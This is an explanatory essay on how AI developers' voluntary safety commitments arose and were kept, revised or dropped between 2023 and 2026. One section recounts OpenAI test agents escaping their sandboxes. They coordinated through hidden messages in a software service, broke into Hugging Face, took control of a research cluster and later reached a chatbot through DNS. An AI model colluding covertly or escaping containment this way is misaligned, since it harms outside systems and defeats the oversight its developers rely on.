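Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, based on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. No law required this, and several of the company's founders had left OpenAI because they wanted to take more care, so the policy is one of the better candidates for a commitment made out of conviction.

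But it also suited the business. Six days later Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4bn in Anthropic, which was selling itself to companies as the reliable choice. Nothing public suggests that Amazon asked for the policy. The promise was also cheap at the time, because Anthropic's models were still well short of the level at which the pause would have mattered. (The company withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls.)

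The commitments were probably easier to accept because they were conditional. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The earlier calls for a moratorium weren't tied to any test. A chief executive might agree to stop if something went wrong later, hoping that it wouldn't, but would never stop for six months because 30,000 strangers asked.

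Britain was to host the first international AI safety summit that autumn, and asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. On 26 October OpenAI announced a new team to prepare for catastrophic risks and said it would write a policy of its own. It published the policy, its Preparedness Framework, on 18 December, less than a month after the board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman. Because OpenAI had announced the plan in October, the boardroom crisis can't have prompted it.

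Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit, in Seoul. At the summit, 16 companies promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. The companies also agreed to publish their frameworks before a third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of that month, though xAI's was a draft.

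The deadline explains this cluster of dates better than any argument about risk could. Medical journals prompted a similar rush when they set a deadline for registering clinical trials, but they could refuse to publish papers on unregistered trials. The governments in Seoul attached no penalty to their deadline, and six signatories had still published nothing when METR counted.

Companies also faced the threat of regulation. On the day of the Seoul announcement, California's Senate passed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophes. Opponents could cite voluntary safeguards in arguing against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but four large companies still met the February deadline, so the threat of SB 1047 can't be the whole explanation. By then the European Union's AI Act had become law, and its duties for developers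 were due to begin six months after the Paris summit.

### OpenAI's former staff

The best evidence for moral pressure before 2026 comes from OpenAI's treatment of departing employees. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control very advanced AI, resigned, and Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

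Altman apologised the next day, saying he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause that threatened people's shares. On 22 May Piper published company documents that contained such terms and were signed by executives, including Altman. A day later OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the promise unless it bound both sides.

Some staff had already objected to the terms privately, without success, so the publicity is the obvious cause of the change. No regulator had acted, and a whistle-blowers' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices contracts that silence employees, became public only in July. OpenAI also had material reasons to move quickly, since it competes for researchers who can work elsewhere and were reading the same articles. It may also have wondered whether a court would enforce the terms.

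Backing down cost OpenAI no money, and the company said it had never taken anyone's shares. But it did free some well-informed critics to speak. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

### From promises to duties

In Europe, the AI Act would bind companies whether or not they made voluntary commitments. The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 as one way of complying. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires developers that sign to assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, to keep a safety framework, and to report serious incidents. The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

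OpenAI said on 11 July 2025 that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Anthropic followed on 21 July and Google on 30 July. Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were also on the first list of signatories, but no large Chinese developer was. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act.

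Every company faced the same moral argument, so it doesn't explain why Meta refused to sign. Companies that signed could expect less paperwork and more certainty about what regulators would accept. Google signed despite saying it feared the rules would slow European AI, so it seems to have chosen the less burdensome of two ways to comply.

In the United States, the states acted first. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law left out most of what developers had fought in the earlier bill. Besides its rules on frameworks, it protects whistle-blowers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or agreed to testing by a federal agency.

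Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether voluntary commitments would help or hinder regulation. OpenAI's request shows how they can hinder it, since a company can cite an existing promise as a reason not to add a legal duty. In California they mostly helped, because legislators could require a safety framework without having to invent one, and the companies could hardly call the requirement impossible to meet.

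New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $30m for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a version closer to California's law, with fines capped at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. From January 2027, when the law takes effect, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

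OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a $1m fine is less than a millionth of that. If these laws change what companies do, it is more likely because a company that misdescribes its safety work is now breaking the law and its staff can say so than because of the fines.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

None of the promises up to this point followed an accident with a frontier model. Several such accidents happened in the summer of 2026, and the worst began in OpenAI's tests of how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

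OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to leave each other messages inside a service for installing software, and used flaws in that service to reach the internet. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for solutions to the test. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board.

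Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI had already begun to restrict its research by then. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls even though they would slow its research. It then stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the lasting changes. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by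 trial and reward. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to stop the run. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of why it introduced the new safeguards. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that the company called them "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. It had decided on 7 August that Astra might have crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Forlini notes that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development at that threshold.

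The dates partly separate these two causes. The first restrictions came more than two weeks before the decision about Astra, so the incident is the better explanation for them. After 7 August, OpenAI added a rule for Astra alone, requiring monitors to cover all its work with tools, not only training and tests. This rule looks like a result of the framework.

Mowshowitz thinks the main reason for the pause may have been that OpenAI's newest models were misaligned, meaning they pursued things their makers didn't intend. Altman said the same of the unreleased models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs a safety nonprofit, arguing that more researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left.

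The company's own interests had also changed, because the agents had attacked OpenAI too and by 19 July had administrator control of one of its research clusters. In the economists' model of a firm deciding whether to buy a safeguard, the incident raised both the harm OpenAI expected and the share of that harm it would bear. Even a company that didn't care about Hugging Face would then have wanted better monitoring.

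The reason the change didn't come earlier is less clear. In late May, an internal team had noticed one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. OpenAI says that the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the attacks. If the Times report is right, the warnings had no effect until an accident proved them correct, whereas OpenAI's account implies that nobody with the power to act had properly heard them.

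OpenAI had already shown some concern for safety before July, though. In June it called for an international body that could slow AI development, joining a similar call by Anthropic (Gizmodo reported both in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes how OpenAI took a popular internal system offline for more testing, which slowed its own work. OpenAI might have extended its monitoring eventually anyway.

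Accidents don't affect all companies the same way either. Anthropic's models also got into outsiders' systems during tests, after someone gave them internet access by mistake. In August Anthropic said its safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary, and it didn't announce a delay of its own until November. Its incidents were less severe, and it was perhaps overconfident in its safeguards.

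### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump now prefers for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

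- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord has no penalty and creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

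Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, and the clause on hacking was plainly written in response. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. In early September, the sponsors of the three strongest state laws on frontier AI called the incidents a warning shot in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). A voluntary accord with a president who disliked new rules was probably the mildest response available.

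The companies explained their commitments in terms of both duty and business. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public had to be confident the technology worked as intended. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a business argument, saying that "Safety is how trust is earned". Amodei signed the accord but called it only a start.

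Meta's signature is informative because Meta had refused to sign the European code fourteen months earlier. Since then, Meta had experienced an incident of its own, and this invitation came from its own president. But regulators don't enforce the document Meta signed, as they do the European code. The promise of outside audits may also add little burden for the other signatories, since the Illinois law will probably require most of them to have audits from 2028.

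### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic gave a team from METR roughly the access its own employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six researchers got company equipment and desks, and that they can use internal tools and talk to staff about risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks.

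Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both the accord and a pledge Amodei had made in his September essay. The essay appeared more than two weeks before the accord, so the plan can't have originated with the accord. Cooperation with evaluators predates both the essay and the accord. In February and March, before any of the break-ins, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

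The summer's incidents probably explain why Anthropic went further. Syzov (2026), writing for the news site InternetUA, noted that a new case of agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and outside inspectors could reassure investors. Its stated reason was that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors.

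According to Syzov, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first product of the new access, shows how much that exception can cover. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is both a safety reason and a commercial one.

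OpenAI had allowed much less. After the break-in, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A commenter on the report's LessWrong edition complained that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent inquiry while setting very restrictive terms, and wanted the law to compel access after serious incidents.

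Amodei now wants such a law too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the principles Amodei proposed for legislation in November. Anthropic already bears that burden, so a law would mainly impose it on rivals, much as a CFC treaty would have suited DuPont. That doesn't make the proposal insincere or a bad idea.

### Appeals that changed nothing visible

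In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and refused food for about a month. He wanted the company to stop racing towards more powerful AI. In London Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, Trazzi for about one week and Sheremet for about two. Trazzi asked Hassabis to state that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other laboratories did, a statement that would have required very little of the company. Neither company changed its plans or publicly agreed to the demands.

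In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he said he thought so. That is close to what Trazzi had wanted, but Hassabis was speaking four months after the strike and didn't mention it.

The campaign group PauseAI has held protests in several countries since 2023 to call for an international halt to frontier AI development. It protested before the Seoul summit. The companies promised safety frameworks there but continued training models. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had public support and scientists agreed it was safe. Well over 100,000 people signed, but no leading developer announced that it would stop.

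Employees have had mixed results. In 2018, Google staff won a pledge that the company would not build AI for weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that in 2026 nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist the US military's demand for looser limits on AI. Any success would be hard to detect, because the signatories asked the companies to keep existing limits.

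A week after OpenAI admitted to the break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces estimates, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind signed on the first day.

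The accord two months later contained nothing like this. The statement may have had more effect on the companies, since leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic also began to talk about "pacing". But OpenAI had imposed its first restrictions a week before the statement appeared, so it can't have caused those.

### What the order of events leaves open

| Outcome | Moral argument | Material pressure | What changed last |
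|---|---|---|---|
| No pause after the March 2023 letter | Companies are risking everyone's safety without consent | Almost none | GPT-4 came out |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Companies are responsible for safe products | Rules in preparation | The government took up the issue |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, September 2023 | Founders' concern about catastrophe | Investors and business customers | Unclear |
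| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2023–24 | Preventing catastrophe | Government attention | A summit was approaching |
| Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed, 2024–25 | Some risks are intolerable | EU law, and for a time SB 1047 | The Paris deadline arrived |
| OpenAI releases former staff, May 2024 | People should be free to warn the public | Recruitment and reputation | The press published the terms |
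| EU code, July 2025 | Preventing severe harm | A binding law with large fines | Duties were weeks away |
| State laws, 2025–26 | The public deserves protection | Fines; promises become enforceable | Legislators used existing frameworks |
| No change after hunger strikes, September 2025 | Racing endangers everyone | Little beyond bad publicity | The strikes began |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring, summer 2026 | Its agents had harmed outsiders | Its own systems were at risk; staff might leave | The break-in, then Astra's test results |
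| White House accord, September 2026 | A "morally binding" duty | Possible laws; public trust | Several companies disclosed incidents |
| METR's access, October 2026 | Accountability to the public | Share sale; possible laws | More incidents, then the accord |

The last column records when a company acted, but the timing doesn't always explain why it acted. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and must have started work on it earlier. The summit probably determined the publication date, while people inside the company had decided months earlier to write a framework. Outsiders can't see those earlier discussions, where a moral argument would be most likely to matter.

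We also can't tell from the dates whether moral or self-interested reasons led OpenAI to respond to the break-in, because it had both at the same time, as DuPont did in March 1988.

The appeals in the table with almost no material pressure behind them changed nothing, but the lack of pressure may not be why, because those appeals also demanded far more. The 2023 letter writers wanted companies to stop their main work for six months, while the White House wanted testing that some of them already did. Perhaps companies would have accepted the White House terms after a moral appeal alone, and perhaps a threat of regulation as weak as the one in July 2023 would not have made them pause. Trazzi's request is the closest example of a demand that was easy to meet and had only moral force behind it. It got no answer at the time, but it is a single case, and a company may refuse a hunger striker partly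 to avoid encouraging others.

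## Which AI safety commitments survived when they became costly

A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep until the company has one. Some of the promises AI developers made between 2023 and 2025 have since been tested, and companies have kept some, rewritten others and quietly dropped a few.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year late. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model, and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed their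 disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did in its ordinary business. If so, the scores partly reflect existing practices rather than the effect of signing.

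Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. But all 16 described what their models could do, which a company would do anyway to sell its models. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, although half the companies didn't make models that produce either.

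These scores measure disclosure, and a company may protect its weights well without publishing how. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a lack of disclosure doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Some of the companies hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The audit can't show whether signing the commitments caused a company to change anything.

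Later scorecards have similar limits. The Future of Life Institute's index of December 2025, which also drew on a questionnaire sent to companies, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't reliably show that companies became less transparent.

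Scorecards like these can miss the most expensive promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling very advanced AI, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this work had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike said as he resigned that the team had been "struggling for compute". The promise had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have argued that most of the computing power would come later, but it dissolved the team that month.

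Companies have also failed to keep promises that would have taken little effort to keep. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. xAI gave itself three months to finish its draft safety framework and took six.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google agreed to help with Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees found out, about 4,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 an executive told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it would keep working with the military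 in other areas.

The staff objected on moral grounds, and they were also expensive to replace. The contract was reportedly worth about $15m at first, and company emails suggested it might grow to $250m a year. Either sum was small compared with the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, which was about $137bn.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10bn, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, and most observers expected Amazon to win, so Google gave up only a small chance of winning the contract.

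By 2024 some AI developers had become more willing to do military work. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January. In November Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to them through the software company Palantir. Google's staff had also lost some of their influence. Two years of layoffs in the industry had made them easier to replace, and in the spring the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government.

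On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of things it would not build, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles still mention human oversight, international law and human rights.

In 2018, Google pledged not to build AI weapons. It kept the pledge for more than six years, while the military market for AI was small and most rivals had similar limits. It dropped the pledge in 2025, about a year after those rivals began to relax their limits, although the case against building weapons was much the same as in 2018.

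### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", but the promise had exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace a footnote that in 2023 let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. From 2024 the footnote covered any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This was much more likely to happen, so the promise had become conditional well before most people noticed.

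Anthropic had to act on part of the policy in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, so it activated stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included tighter security and misuse classifiers. An earlier research version of the classifiers had added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, a real cost for a company that charges by the word.

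Anthropic cites these classifiers as proof that the policy forced it to build better safeguards. That is plausible, and OpenAI switched on similar protections two months later under a framework with a similar rule. But both companies also had good reason to fear being blamed for a biological attack, and outsiders can't tell how soon they would have acted without a written policy.

Anthropic also made the requirement easier to meet. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, it removed sophisticated insiders and employees compromised by a foreign state from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing the model. It argued that the main risk came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as it had to meet the commitment.

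#### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and release, unless a rival is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause; delays promised only in certain competitive situations |
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections |
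| Theft of weights by foreign states | Stronger security promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, tied to non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

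The company kept its safety officer and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously. It also promised a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures.

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial finished. It could still add safeguards as a precaution, but it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and the uncertain result persuaded hardly any of them.

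Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate, in which governments put growth and competitiveness ahead of safety. Its last reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable states' top-priority attacks was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to pass them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

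All three problems existed, but none had forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It concedes that this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would require too great a sacrifice, so nobody learned whether the company would have kept it.

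Anthropic was closer to crossing the threshold for AI research. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but admitted that it was getting hard to be confident and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one, though it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of what the old rule would have required. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

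#### The argument over broken trust

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but thought the old policy had given a false impression of how firmly the company was committed.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz interprets Karnofsky as believing that making specific commitments was a mistake and preferring ambitious goals. Mowshowitz treats the change as going back on promises, and adds that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when the company made them. The LessWrong edition includes a reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty, and a reader then asked where he had said so in advance.

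Readers of Karnofsky's essay also argued over whether anyone had promised to pause alone. One reader quoted an earlier text in which developers would delay a model "if needed" to get safeguards ready, and thought it would be strange if this carried an unstated "unless others don't". But the same text included a warning that responsible companies might end up keeping such commitments while others ignored them. Careful readers could have known about the exceptions, but Anthropic had benefited from being seen as the company that would stop, and Williams and Freund fault it for never correcting that impression.

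Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept most of it. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and argue that it was adding little risk, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the third. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more, and that Anthropic would still be evaluating its own work. They added that if the real problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei did campaign harder for regulation that autumn.

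*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an early advocate of such policies, predicted that they would make safeguards more urgent and a pause more likely. But it argued that voluntary adoption could not replace regulation because all developers were unlikely to take part.

#### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and then gave its independent trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. In July it committed to disclosing when it had cut something from the public version of a report. It also reduced the number of employees who must receive the uncut version, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200.

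Anthropic changed the definition of its AI research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July definition, a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools make research dramatically faster but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. This may be a sensible definition of runaway progress, but it also means Anthropic could rely very heavily on AI to do research without crossing the threshold.

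Anthropic has met some of its non-binding goals early. It had launched its planned long-shot security projects by 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, though launching them is easier than finishing them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains a better example. The company had given itself until January 2027 to build a method that would find more ways round its biological-weapons classifiers than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, and was only moderately confident that it would succeed. It reported success in October. Anthropic judged the result itself, but a goal with a deadline and a specific comparison to beat is much easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable.

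### Pauses and withheld models

Some of Anthropic's most expensive acts of restraint did not fulfil any promise. In the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, it had a working version of Claude but withheld it, partly because it feared starting a race. That may have cost it much of the consumer market, though nobody knew then how large that market would be. In April 2026 it offered a model with exceptional hacking abilities only to selected organisations. Its written policy did not require this, because version 3.0 had dropped the policy's references to cyberattacks two months earlier.

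OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development for one at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. The company's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees these requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold.

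OpenAI faced the same kind of ambiguity that Anthropic had complained about, and treated an uncertain result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. Uncertain results make it harder to convince other companies, but a developer can still decide in advance to act on them.

The two-week training pause after the break-in at Hugging Face was a separate decision, as was OpenAI's postponement of its largest planned run. The company wanted to do smaller runs first to see how the models behaved. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai that Altman said the next model was still coming soon and the pause would affect later ones.

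The timing was awkward for OpenAI. According to Liu, its second-quarter revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7bn and its operating loss had risen to $12.3bn, while Anthropic's revenue had passed $11.5bn. Some investors were disappointed. OpenAI was losing about $135m a day, so delaying the extra revenue from better models could be expensive, although it continued to sell its existing ones. Liu also reported that some people online suspected a safety pause could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders had little evidence to distinguish a genuine safety pause from an excuse.

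Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that on 20 September an agent without internet access had found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, through the service that translates web addresses into numbers. OpenAI published a technical account of the gap and stopped training again until it had closed it and tested the repair. An OpenAI researcher wrote that "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped", which means that the company wasn't running them at all. Monitors had raised the alarm within 15 minutes, according to Beijing Business Today (2026), and OpenAI decided not to restart the run that had produced the escape. OpenAI probably didn't choose this explanation as a flattering excuse, because it meant announcing that its new security had failed within five weeks.

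The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its own incidents. If that is accurate, the two companies' actions over the summer were more similar than their announcements.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November followed the same pattern as its earlier restraint. The July policy contained no threshold for hacking. For models that might act against their makers' wishes, it committed Anthropic only to describing the risk and the monitoring. Anthropic's rules allowed it to go ahead unless it believed its model was far more capable than any that others would soon have. Nolan reported that the announcement came as criticism grew from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally.

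### Are cost, rivals and law enough to explain the record?

One possible explanation for much of this is that companies keep a commitment only while it is easy to keep, rivals match it or a law backs it. OpenAI's promise of computing power was expensive, no rival had made a similar one and no law required it, and it failed within a year. Google's weapons pledge lasted until other companies entered the market. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when it came to believe it might have to pause alone.

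The companies have written the condition about rivals into their own policies. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic now promises to delay a very capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can argue convincingly that its risks are contained. One careless rival close behind would release Anthropic from both promises, and people worry most about a race in that situation.

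Legal backing has protected safety commitments less than one might expect. Eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law requires a developer to follow its framework, but the developer can still change the framework if it explains any important changes. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance. A framework's current wording can also be open to dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it did not require those safeguards.

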